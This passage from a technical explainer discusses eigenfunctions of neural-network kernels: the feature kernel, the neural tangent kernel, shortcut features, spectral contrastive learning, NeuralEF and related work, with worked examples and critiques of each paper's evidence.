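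By a common standard, a pattern of activity is a representation if we can reliably decode the information from it and if changing it changes behaviour in the expected way. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a similar view. An eigenfunction with substantial utilisation meets the first condition because it is an exact linear function of the activations. It meets the second in the sense that removing it changes the output by a known amount. But many other linear combinations of the activations, including mixtures of several eigenfunctions, also meet both conditions. Eigenfunctions differ from these combinations in their role in how the last layer learns, and they can play that role without corresponding to any concept a person would recognise.

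## How do eigenfunctions of other operators compare?

Kernels other than the feature kernel also have eigenfunctions. The neural tangent kernel covers all of a network's parameters instead of just the last layer. Other kernels describe relations within the data and exist before anyone trains a network.

### All parameters instead of the last layer

For a network with several outputs, the neural tangent kernel has one entry for each pair of outputs i and j:

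K_ij(x, x') = Σ_μ (∂f_i(x)/∂θ_μ)(∂f_j(x')/∂θ_μ),

where the sum runs over all parameters θ_μ. The last layer contributes one copy of the feature kernel per output, and nothing if i ≠ j because no two outputs share last-layer weights. If only the last layer trains, this is the whole sum. Apart from the constant that a bias adds, the tangent kernel then has the same eigenfunctions as T.

When the hidden layers are also trained, the leading eigenfunction of the tangent kernel can be a function that the last layer cannot express. Take f(x) = w(x + b)², with trainable w and b and x uniform from −1 to 1. At w = 1 and b = 0, the only activation is x², so T has one eigenfunction, √5·x², with eigenvalue 1/5. The derivatives of f are x² with respect to w and 2x with respect to b, so the tangent kernel is x²x'² + 4xx'. Its leading eigenfunction is √3·x, with eigenvalue 4/3, because a small step on b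 shifts the parabola sideways, which changes the output by a multiple of x. The output is a combination of T's eigenfunctions, whereas the tangent kernel's eigenfunctions describe how a small step can change the output. The tangent kernel also depends on the last-layer weight w. The eigenvalue of √3·x rises to 16/3 at w = 2 and falls to zero at w = 0, where the tangent kernel equals T's kernel.

The tangent kernel takes much more memory to compute. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) estimates that the gradients for 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters would fill 40,000 gigabytes. The matrix M for a layer of 640 activations takes less than two megabytes. For large models, Lin uses the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the leading eigenvectors from products of the kernel matrix with vectors, without storing the kernel matrix itself.

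At infinite width, the tangent kernel depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels, as *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) points out. To study what a network has learned, researchers therefore use the empirical tangent kernel, which they compute from a finite network's gradients at its current weights.

### Shortcut features

A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training set but not elsewhere, such as a watery background in photographs of waterbirds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) defines a network's features as the eigenfunctions of its neural tangent kernel and argues that shortcuts are the features with large eigenvalues.

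Their theorems concern linear networks, whose tangent kernel at infinite width is proportional to x·x'. The eigenfunctions are then the uncentred principal components of the inputs. The inputs come from several Gaussian clusters, where cluster k has weight π_k, mean μ_k and variance σ_k² in every direction. If the means are orthogonal, each mean direction gives an eigenfunction with eigenvalue

π_k|μ_k|² + Σ_j π_j σ_j².

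Lim and colleagues assume that the shortcut agrees with the label in most of the data. The corresponding clusters then have large weights, and the network learns their directions first.

The imbalance can persist after training. For example, suppose 95% of the inputs form a cluster labelled +1 and the other 5% form a cluster labelled −1. The cluster means are orthogonal and have length one, and each cluster has a variance of 0.1. The eigenvalues are then 1.05 and 0.15. The best linear function without a bias equals 0.90 at the centre of the large cluster but only −0.33 at the centre of the small one. It misclassifies about 0.15% of the large cluster and 14% of the small one. With a variance of 0.001, the values at the centres are 0.999 and −0.98, so the imbalance almost disappears.

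This second result describes the best linear function for the distribution, so it doesn't depend on lazy training. It also holds for squared error, which Lim and colleagues use to argue against the explanation that shortcuts arise because cross-entropy training tends to maximise the margin between classes. However, both results hold only when the cluster means have similar lengths. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a longer mean raises the eigenvalue but can lower the weight that the trained network gives to that direction.

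For real images, they measured how well a label aligns with the leading eigenvectors of the empirical tangent kernel, which they call the label's availability. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training images show the bird against its usual background, and on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blonde hair. On 500 training images from each dataset, the shortcut label had higher availability than the correct label. In a smaller network on digits with a patch in the corner, the shortcut's availability rose with the size of the patch.

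The network's predictions also agreed better with the shortcut labels than with the correct ones, but this was to be expected, because Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting those predictions. The difference in availability is more informative, though it may have a simpler cause. The researchers set the last-layer weights to zero before fine-tuning, so the first measurement was of the feature kernel alone. They also didn't centre the kernel. A label that is +1 on only 15% of images has about half its mean square along the constant function, which is often close to the leading eigenfunction, so availability can be high just because one label value is much more common than the other.

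### Recovering known features

Lin tested the empirical tangent kernel on networks whose features are known from earlier work. The first learned to add two numbers a and b modulo 29. It had one hidden layer of 512 neurons, each of which squares the weighted sum of its inputs. After grokking, such a network computes waves in a and waves in b in its first layer, and the squaring turns them into waves in a + b and waves in a − b. Each of these four families of waves contains 28 functions, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies.

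The spectrum had two groups of 56 eigenvalues, each followed by a sharp drop. To compare a group with a family, Lin summed the squared inner products between their orthonormal bases. A perfect match scores 28, and random vectors score about 1.8. The first group scored 27.5 with the waves in a, and the second scored 26.5 with the waves in a + b. The second group's overlap with the waves in a + b grew during training, fastest near the onset of grokking.

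The first group is weaker evidence of learning, because it was already present at initialisation. The first layer's part of the kernel contains the factor x·x', which is zero unless the two inputs share a value of a or b, and waves in a and b approximately diagonalise any such kernel. T alone would probably have found the second group. In the known solution, each neuron squares a sum of the form cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ), with random phases φ and ψ. The square contains waves in a + b and a − b with amplitude 1, and waves in 2a and 2b with amplitude ½. After averaging over many neurons, the eigenvalue of the sum and difference waves would be four times that of the waves in 2a and 2b, so the sum and difference waves would come directly after the constant function.

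Lin's second experiment does test T, although the paper doesn't present it that way. Lin trained a one-layer transformer on the same task with cross-entropy and computed a separate tangent kernel for each layer's parameters. The last layer's tangent kernel is the feature kernel. The transformer used only two frequencies, so there were four waves in a + b. The five leading eigenfunctions scored 3.97 out of 4 with these waves, and the fifth dimension was probably the constant function. The next four eigenfunctions scored 3.92 with the corresponding waves in a and b. The transformer had 29 outputs but apparently relied on about five eigenfunctions, which cross-entropy allows.

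An earlier version of Lin's paper also covered the toy models of superposition, in which 50 features share fewer than 50 neurons. The tangent kernel's spectrum dropped once at the number of features the model could reconstruct and again at 50. T has too few positive eigenvalues to show the second drop.

In Gemma-3-270M, a real language model, Lin compared the tangent kernel with principal components of the activations, which are close relatives of T's eigenfunctions. Lin used 1,024 short passages from TinyStories and tested 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as being a verb or a plural. Each method produced 25 directions for each of the model's 18 layers. Lin used half of the passages to choose the best direction for each property and the other half to score it. The score was the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above one without it. The tangent kernel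 scored higher on 13 of the 14 properties, by 0.03 on average. For nouns, it scored 0.994, compared with 0.964 for principal components.

The tangent kernel's advantage is consistent but modest, and the kernel had extra information. Its gradients depend on how each layer affects the prediction of the next word, while a layer's principal components reflect only what varies in that layer. Lin did not change the model along any of these directions, so the experiment cannot show that the model uses them.

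### Contrastive learning as a spectral decomposition

A kernel can also come from the data alone. In contrastive learning, a network learns from unlabelled images. For each image, one generates several augmented views by random cropping, recolouring or blurring, and trains the network to give views of the same image similar activations. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, connect this to the kernel

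κ(x, x') = p(x, x')/(p(x)p(x')),

where p(x, x') is the probability of obtaining x and x' as two views of one random image. It measures how much more often the two views occur together than they would by chance. We cannot compute its eigenfunctions from a table of training images, because two different images almost never share a view and nearly every entry would be zero.

HaoChen and colleagues instead train a network on the loss

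L = −2E[Φ(x)·Φ(x⁺)] + E[(Φ(x)·Φ(x⁻))²],

where x⁺ is a second view of the same image and x⁻ is a view of an independently drawn image. To see why this works, consider the mean squared difference between κ(x, x') and Φ(x)·Φ(x') over independent x and x'. Expanding the square gives a constant, the second term of L, and −2E[κ(x, x')Φ(x)·Φ(x')]. Multiplying by κ turns an average over independent pairs into an average over views of the same image, so this last part is the first term of L. Minimising L therefore means approximating κ as closely as possible with p activations. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best approximation keeps the p leading eigenfunctions ψ_k of κ, with eigenvalues γ_k, so that

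Φ(x)·Φ(x') = Σ_k γ_k ψ_k(x) ψ_k(x').

The left-hand side is the feature kernel. At the minimum, T therefore has the same eigenfunctions and eigenvalues as κ, up to the p-th.

For example, suppose the views fall into two equally common groups, and two views of one image belong to the same group 90% of the time. If nothing else distinguishes the views, κ is 1.8 within a group and 0.2 between groups. The eigenfunctions are the constant function, with eigenvalue 1, and the function that is +1 on one group and −1 on the other, with eigenvalue 0.8. A network with two activations could learn 1 and ±0.894, or any rotation of this pair, and T would be the same.

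HaoChen and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier on these activations makes few errors if augmentation rarely hides an image's class and the views don't split into too many separate clusters. The theorems assume that the network can represent the function that minimizes the loss and that training finds it. In their experiments, classifiers using these activations did about as well as those using activations from other methods. This supports using the loss but doesn't test whether the network found the eigenfunctions.

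### Training a network to output eigenfunctions

Deng, Shi and Zhu (2022), in *NeuralEF*, train networks to output the individual eigenfunctions of any chosen kernel in order. Let A be the kernel's integral operator, let g_j be the j-th output, and let R_ij = ⟨g_i, A g_j⟩. Each output g_j maximises

R_jj − Σ_{i<j} R_ij²/R_ii,

subject to having mean square one. A final layer enforces this condition by dividing each output by its root mean square over the batch.

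The first output has no penalty, so it maximises ⟨g_1, A g_1⟩ and becomes the leading eigenfunction e_1. For the second output, the component along e_1 adds ρ_1⟨e_1, g_2⟩² to R_22, which the penalty cancels. Only components along the other eigenfunctions can then increase the objective, so the best choice is e_2. The same argument applies to each later output. The eigenfunctions are learned in order because each output is penalised only for overlapping with earlier outputs.

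The Nyström method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of samples, and for most kernels it needs all the samples to evaluate each new input. After training, NeuralEF needs only a pass through its networks. Deng and colleagues found that NeuralEF's eigenfunctions matched those from the Nyström method for simple kernels. For the empirical tangent kernel of a 20-layer residual network that distinguishes aeroplanes from cars, NeuralEF approximated the ten largest eigenvalues with small errors. Ten eigenfunctions were too few to reproduce the kernel accurately, probably because its spectrum has a long tail.

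In the follow-up paper *Neural Eigenfunctions Are Structured Representation Learners*, Deng, Cui and colleagues (2022) used the kernel κ of augmented views and a single network with thousands of outputs. Because the outputs are ordered, one can keep only the first few. In image retrieval, the method achieved results similar to its competitors' with up to 16 times fewer outputs. Keeping very many outputs worsened the results, perhaps because the method learns eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues poorly. The order does not help a linear classifier, which can undo any mixing of the outputs, and Deng and colleagues removed it when testing with one.

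### Labels and other contexts

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, extend the spectral view to many kinds of pretraining. Each input x comes with a context a, which may be a label, an augmented view or a neighbouring data point. The central object is the operator that turns a function g of the context into a function of the input:

(E g)(x) = average of g(a) given x.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the best solutions of several standard objectives span the leading singular functions of this operator, in some cases with an extra weighting that depends on the loss. The input-side singular functions are the eigenfunctions of E E*, where E* averages over inputs given the context.

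If the context is one of C equally common classes and each input belongs to exactly one class, E E* is the minimum projection operator without its separate weight on the constant function. The theorem determines only the span of the activations, so it cannot explain why the class means form a simplex, as Zhai and colleagues point out. For a network with 512 activations and ten classes, it also leaves about 500 directions undetermined.

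Another theorem is that no other set of the same number of activations has a lower worst-case error on "compatible" tasks. Compatibility is the square root of the average squared singular value, weighted by the target's share along each singular function. Compatible tasks are therefore those that lie mostly along the leading singular functions, which makes the theorem less surprising than it sounds.

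Zhai and colleagues also measured how closely trained networks match the theory. They used a small dataset about abalone and defined the context as one of an input's 30 nearest neighbours, which let them compute the exact eigenfunctions. With a suitable width and depth, the span of a network's 128 outputs had a correlation of up to 0.9 with the span of the 128 leading eigenfunctions. Making the network larger eventually reduced the agreement. They infer that scaling up a model has diminishing returns once its span is close to the right one, but one small tabular dataset is weak evidence for a claim about large models.

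### Must T have the same eigenfunctions?

The operator T can differ between two sets of activations even when they span the same functions. In *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning*, Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025) stress that common pretraining objectives recover only the span of the eigenfunctions, while the individual eigenfunctions and their eigenvalues would show which features matter most. The table shows what follows for T if a network reaches the best possible solution and we take its outputs as Φ.

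| objective | what the solution determines | eigenvalues of T |
|---|---|---|
| spectral contrastive loss | the outputs, up to a rotation | the same as those of κ |
| similar views, with uncorrelated outputs of variance one | the span | all 1 after centring |
| NeuralEF | each output, up to its sign | all 1 |
| squared error on labels | at most the span | not determined |

In the first case, the eigenvectors of M undo the rotation, so T recovers the eigenfunctions in order. NeuralEF's outputs are already in order, but T does not preserve it. The outputs are orthogonal and have equal mean squares, so M is the identity matrix and every linear combination of them is an eigenfunction of T with the same eigenvalue. Multiplying each output by the square root of its eigenvalue under the original operator would restore the order.

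The equality may also fail in practice because the theorems apply only to the layer that enters the loss. Deng and colleagues, for example, placed two extra layers between their residual network and the loss, but classified images from the activations before those layers. The theorems do not determine T for these earlier activations. At the output itself, the largest eigenvalue of T under the spectral contrastive loss should be 1, with a constant eigenfunction, which is easy to test.
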